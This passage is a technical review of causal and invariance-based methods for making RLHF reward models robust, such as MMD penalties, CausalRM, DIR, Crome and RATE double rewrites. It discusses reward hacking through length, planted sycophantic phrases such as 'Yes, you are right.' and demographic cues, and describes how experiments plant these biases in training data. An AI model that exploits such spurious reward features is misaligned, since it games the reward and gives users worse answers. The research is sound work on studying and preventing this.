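It is also unclear how the penalty would detect this kind of shortcut. The topic is in the review, which is part of the prompt, so both responses in a pair have the same value of $Z$. A reward model could give "positive" a 1 and "negative" a 0 for every review that mentions food. Its rewards on those reviews would be half 1s and half 0s, as they would be if it judged each review correctly, and the unconditional penalty would be zero. The conditional penalty can detect the shortcut, but only if the training data include food reviews for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In practice the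 shortcut may make the model more confident about food reviews, which would spread their rewards further apart and create a difference that either penalty could reduce. Wang and colleagues do not examine whether this happens.

### Discrimination

For the last experiment, the researchers selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contained at least one demographic keyword. The 60 bins combine four age groups, three genders and five racial groups.

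The keyword lists are crude:

- "Gay" and "lesbian" count as non-binary, although they describe sexual orientation. A conversation about a gay man matches two of the three genders.
- "Sophisticated" and "mature" count as middle-aged.
- "Old" counts as elderly, so a literal search would include an old car or a child who is five years old.
- "White" and "black" are racial terms even when they refer to paint or coffee, and "Middle Eastern" counts as white.

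Each bin requires an age, a gender and a race, but many conversations mention only one of these and so fit no bin. The researchers also selected conversations by nationality and religion, using keywords such as "canadian" and "church", but the bins include neither attribute. They do not explain how they handled conversations that fit no bin. If they put many of these in arbitrary bins, the penalty compared groups that had little to do with demographics.

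The evaluation was better designed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, where "yes" always favors the person. They varied only the person's age, gender and race. The explicit version of each question states all three, while the implicit version states the age and gives a name that suggests gender and race. Since nothing else changes, this is the closest of the four experiments to a test of counterfactual invariance, though it tests the policy rather than the reward model.

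The discrimination score is a coefficient from a regression on the log-odds of "yes". It compares each group with a white 60-year-old man. Zero means no discrimination, and a negative score means discrimination against the group. With a score of +1.0, a 50% chance of "yes" becomes 73%. Tamkin and colleagues report a signed score for each gender and racial group. Wang and colleagues report a single positive number for each attribute and treat lower as better, without explaining how they combined the groups.

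| Attribute | Starting model | Vanilla | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, explicit | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Race, explicit | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Age, explicit | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gender, implicit | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Race, implicit | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Age, implicit | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
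| Overall average | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The explicit scores are all tiny. Even the largest, 0.032, would move a 50% chance by less than one percentage point, so the improvements in gender and race bias and the increase in age bias hardly matter. The unconditional penalty lowered all three implicit scores. The conditional penalty made implicit gender bias worse, raising the score from 0.181 to 0.264, which is enough to move a 50% chance to 56.6% instead of 54.5%.

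Age in the implicit version accounts for about 60% of the unconditional variant's overall gain and all of the conditional variant's net gain. But the question states the person's age as a number in both versions, so this part of the test is not implicit. The vanilla model's age bias also differs oddly between the versions, at 0.007 in one and 0.261 in the other, and the paper gives no confidence intervals that would help explain the difference. The paper also miscalculates the average of the conditional variant's three implicit scores as 0.158. It should be 0.168, which would make the variant's overall average 0.089.

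To check for side effects, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the CRM and vanilla policies' responses to 1,000 ordinary HH-RLHF prompts, and they report little change in quality. They did not compare the CRM with prompt changes, which require no training. In tests on Claude 2, Tamkin and colleagues reduced the average score to about 0.15 by adding a statement that discrimination is illegal or an instruction to ignore demographic details. The resulting decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

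### Choosing the factor, the weight and the variant

In all four experiments, the researchers knew the spurious factor before training and could measure it with a token count, a phrase search, existing labels or a keyword list. They planted the bias in the flattery data and amplified it in the reviews. None of the experiments tests whether a policy that can no longer gain reward from the spurious factor starts to exploit another one, so they don't show how much reward hacking the method prevents overall.

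The penalty's weight also needed tuning. For the conditional variant, Wang and colleagues used 0.1 on the Yelp and Amazon reviews and 0.3 on IMDB. For the unconditional variant, they used 0.5 on Yelp, 1 on Amazon and 3 on IMDB. They do not say how they chose these values. If they chose them by measuring bias on the test data, the reported reductions are too optimistic. Someone with a new dataset would need to measure the bias separately to tune the weight.

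*Beyond Reward Hacking* also gives no rule for choosing between the conditional and unconditional penalties. Its causal diagram implies the unconditional one, but the conditional penalty did much better on flattery and removed more topic bias, though it lost a lot of accuracy on IMDB. The unconditional penalty did better on discrimination. Veitch and colleagues' theorem would at least have given a reason to prefer one variant for each dataset, but the paper doesn't use it this way and leaves the trade-off to future work.

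The experiments also omit the simplest test of invariance, which is to change the spurious factor in a response and see whether the reward changes. In the flattery data, this would only have required deleting four words and rescoring the response.

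## Independent tests and competing methods

In a later paper from another group, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the MMD penalty with a vanilla reward model and several rivals. One rival, *ODIN*, trains one output to follow length and another to ignore it, and uses the second to guide the policy. Another, CausalRM, is Yang and colleagues' own method, which needs no named spurious factor and is different from the CRM.

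In the mathematics test, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model scored the correct one higher. ODIN and the MMD penalty treated length as the spurious factor. The dialogue test resembled Wang and colleagues' flattery experiment. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected responses in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each, so the phrase no longer indicated which response was better.

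The table gives accuracy in percent. Familiar data come from the same collections as the training pairs, and unfamiliar data come from other collections. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the model's internal representation to keep only what helps predict preferences.

| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Planted phrase, familiar | Planted phrase, unfamiliar |
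|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

The penalty beat the vanilla model in every column, most clearly in the two phrase columns. Planting the phrase lowered the vanilla model's score on familiar data by 11.4 points, and the model with the penalty scored 7.9 points higher. But InfoRM, which had no information about the phrase, came within 0.6 points of the penalty in both phrase columns, so naming the factor in advance helped very little here. In mathematics the penalty gained only 1.4 and 0.6 points. The vanilla model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, and the paper gives no such figure for the penalty, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

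To measure length bias, the researchers grouped the correct solutions by length, averaged the normalized rewards in each group, and took the standard deviation of these averages. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.03 for CausalRM. This order is surprising because the MMD penalty is designed to make rewards similar across such groups, while CausalRM has no term that does so.

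The way they ran the penalty may explain part of the gap. In describing the comparison, they do not report whether they used the conditional or the unconditional penalty, or how large its weight was. The conditional penalty compares correct solutions only with each other, as their measure does, and suits the way they planted the phrase. If they used the unconditional penalty, the test understates what the method can do. They were also testing a competitor's method against their own, and may have written the code for it themselves, since Li and colleagues had found no public code.

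Yang and colleagues compare ODIN and the MMD penalty only as reward models and report no policies trained with them. This limits the comparison, because a reward model's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to the policy that PPO will produce. InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the vanilla model on familiar mathematics, but its policy solved 48.0% of the problems, against 67.8% for the vanilla model's policy, because it often cut solutions short or left out the final answer in the required format. GoalRM, also in the study, was slightly less accurate than the vanilla model on unfamiliar problems, but its policy solved 88.5% of them, against 83.1%. CausalRM's policy did best, solving 74.0% of familiar and 89.6% of unfamiliar problems.

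### How CausalRM works without a named factor

CausalRM takes the internal representation from which a vanilla model computes the reward, $h$, and converts it into two shorter lists, $z^c$ with 128 numbers and $z^{nc}$ with 512, which are meant to hold the causal and the non-causal features of the response. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$ alone. Training combines four aims:

1. The rewards must predict the preferences, as in the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
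2. The two lists together must allow a decoder to reconstruct $h$, so that the model cannot simply discard most of the information.
3. A KL term on each list limits how much information it can carry.
4. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the preferred response from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail.

None of these aims identifies length as spurious. If length predicts the preferences in the training data, the adversary can use it, so the fourth aim pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. The second aim then encourages the model to store it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. Only the information limit on $z^c$ works against this, and it removes features that contribute little to prediction, whether or not they cause the preference. The adversary still helps in practice, though the argument for the method does not explain why. Without it, the variation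 of reward with length rose from 0.03 to 0.13, and accuracy on familiar data with the planted phrase fell from 70.6% to 67.3%.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a learned list can recover the causal features, up to a reversible recoding, under these assumptions:

- The causal and spurious features together determine the model's representation, and the representation determines them.
- The data come from several environments that differ only in the spurious features, and any event that involves those features has a different probability in at least two environments.
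- The learned list has the same distribution in every environment.
- The learned list contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true causal features contain nothing superfluous.

The second assumption is nearly the same as the demanding one in Ng and colleagues' theorem. The third is a property that training would have to produce, but the objective does not compare environments. The theorem therefore describes what would follow if CausalRM had learned an invariant representation, but does not show that it learns one. The researchers call recovering causal mechanisms from observed preferences an open challenge.

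The researchers did edit responses and score them again, a kind of test missing from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. When they replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM lowered its reward in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the vanilla model. This shows that CausalRM responds better to a change that should affect the reward. Testing invariance would require changing something that should not affect the reward, such as length, and the researchers report no such test.

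### Penalizing dependence within a pair

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the named factor but replaces the MMD with mutual information. This quantity measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Like the MMD, it can detect relationships that a linear correlation misses. The objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{predicted preference};\, x, y, \bar{y}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b)$$

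where $y$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two responses to prompt $x$, and $b$ records how they differ in the spurious factor. For length, $b$ is 1 if the chosen response is the longer one and 0 if not. Maximizing a lower bound on the first term amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss.

The second term is too hard to compute, so DIR estimates an upper bound on it. A small classifier predicts $b$ from the difference between the two responses' internal representations. Training penalizes the reward model when the classifier gives the pair's true $b$ a higher probability than it gives the values of $b$ from other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model, so the classifier keeps adapting to any information about length that remains.

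Because DIR uses differences within a pair, it can detect a model that always prefers the longer of two answers, even when pooling responses into bins would hide this preference. Like the conditional penalty, however, it can penalize an unbiased reward model. If annotators favor length, longer winners have smaller leads in quality than shorter ones, and DIR penalizes even an unbiased model for reflecting this difference.

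DIR modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length. After training on a public set of about 80,000 pairs, the correlation on RM-Bench was 0.468 with DIR and 0.533 without it. DIR improved the policies more. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, PPO with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for the next best method. Its answers on a separate chat benchmark averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

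Li and colleagues also added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of their training pairs. In 70% of those pairs they attached it to the chosen response, and in the rest to the rejected one. When they then added the phrase to the rejected responses in the test data, the vanilla model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

Real data contain several biases at once, so the researchers also tried removing two together, with the phrase in 40% of the pairs. Accuracy on the test with flattering rejected responses was 82.6% for the vanilla model, 88.6% when DIR targeted the phrase alone and 84.4% when it targeted both the phrase and length. The correlation with length also fell less when DIR targeted both than when it targeted length alone. Both biases still stayed below the vanilla level.

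### Training on rewritten responses

Two methods train on rewritten responses, the kind of data that Wang and colleagues thought too hard to obtain.

Kim and colleagues apply the idea to length. They generate pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content, so that length and quality vary separately in the reward model's training data. The developer still has to identify length as the problem.

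*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method that identifies the qualities of a good answer, so spurious factors don't have to be named. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these attributes. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question, such as two answers about a seventeenth-century comedy with a question about computer cables. Neither answer is useful there, so the training label is a tie, and the reward model must give both the same score however much they differ in length or style.

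Crome raised average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by up to 5.3%, with gains of up to 12.4% in safety and 7.1% in reasoning. It also improved policies trained with DPO. However, the method depends on which attributes the language model chooses. In one of the paper's examples, these include conciseness, so the reward model learns to favor an answer partly because it is shorter. The reward model also learns from the ties to ignore style only when both answers are irrelevant, so it could still favor the longer of two relevant answers.

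Correcting the reward model after training takes less compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) takes the neurons most correlated with five stylistic features, fewer than 2% of the model's total, and resets them to their median values during scoring. This raised one model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 67.95% to 68.55% and lowered another's from 71.33% to 71.24%.

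### Measuring a feature's effect with rewrites of rewrites

Rewriting can also show how much a reward model really depends on a feature. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the feature. The naive approach is to compare the average reward of existing responses that have the feature with that of responses that lack it. If long answers also tend to be more accurate, this comparison credits length with the effect of accuracy.

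In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to change the feature being tested, but they found that the model changes other things too. In one test, the feature was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. The researchers added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel, and one of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Someone comparing the two scores directly would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

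Their remedy is to rewrite twice. They had GPT-4o turn the new version back into one that begins with a vowel, and this also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of errors, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method for their test pairs.

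On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also found that a reward model built to reduce length bias had improved on its predecessor by less than the naive estimates.

This matters for the MMD penalty because the unconditional version penalizes the difference in rewards found by a naive comparison, whatever its cause. The length measures of Yang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are naive in the same sense, so a fall from 0.533 to 0.468 could mean that the reward model relies less on length, or that it gives lower rewards for qualities that accompany length. Length hacking is still real, since Singhal and colleagues found that PPO more than doubled the length of a policy's answers.

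Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer if its accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effects of everything else. The first condition is plausible for spelling corrections but less so for length, because a model that lengthens an answer may add a useful fact or a mistake, while one that shortens it can only remove them. The estimate is also an average, so opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out, as they can in the MMD penalty.

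### Invariance in the policy

The methods so far try to correct the reward model, in the expectation that this will also correct the policy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy itself to be invariant. It addresses demographic terms in the prompt, whereas most of the work on reward models addresses features of the response. Its data consist of 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. For 1,737 of these pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer.

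The researchers first scored identical responses under both versions of each prompt. A widely used reward model gave them about 0.24 points more on average when the prompt described the person as white or as male. This constant advantage has no effect in GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. A smaller effect does affect training. Responses written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.33 points higher under that version than under the Black version, while responses written for the Black version scored only 0.15 points higher under the white one. The reward model therefore favors answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and GRPO trains the policy to tailor them. With ordinary GRPO, both helpfulness and the differences in how the policy treated the groups increased.

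The study's most successful remedy takes the responses to one version of a prompt and swaps their demographic words to match the other version. It then scores both these edited responses and the responses originally written for the other version under that second prompt. A penalty grows with the squared difference between the two average rewards. Because both sets are scored under the same prompt, any constant amount the prompt adds to the reward cancels out. The resulting policy earned about as much reward on neutral prompts as the policy trained with ordinary GRPO, and language-model judges rated its open-ended answers the most even-handed of the five methods in the study. But it was still less invariant than the starting model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on data without demographic references.

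Another of their methods made the policy's word-by-word probabilities similar for both versions of a prompt. It did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse in open-ended writing, where the policy inserted short remarks about the person's group. Wang and colleagues measured discrimination only with yes-or-no decisions, so their results may not extend to ordinary answers.

The approach also suggests why an invariant reward model may not be enough. Under a reward and a KL limit, the optimal policy is

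$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has two answers, one technical and one reassuring, and an invariant reward model gives both the same score whoever asks. If the reference model gives the technical answer to 60% of men and 40% of women, the optimal policy does the same. The policy still depends on gender even though the reward doesn't, because nothing in the training compares the answers the two groups receive. When one answer earns a higher reward, the policy gives it more often to both groups, and with a small $\beta$ the gap nearly disappears. The remaining differences are therefore mainly between answers that the reward model rates about equally.

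Demir and colleagues did not test this, since they never trained a policy with an invariant reward model. Their starting policy was already close to invariant, and they attribute part of the bias that later developed to the reward model's reaction to demographic cues. An invariant reward model might have prevented much of that bias in their setting, and they name developing such models as future work.
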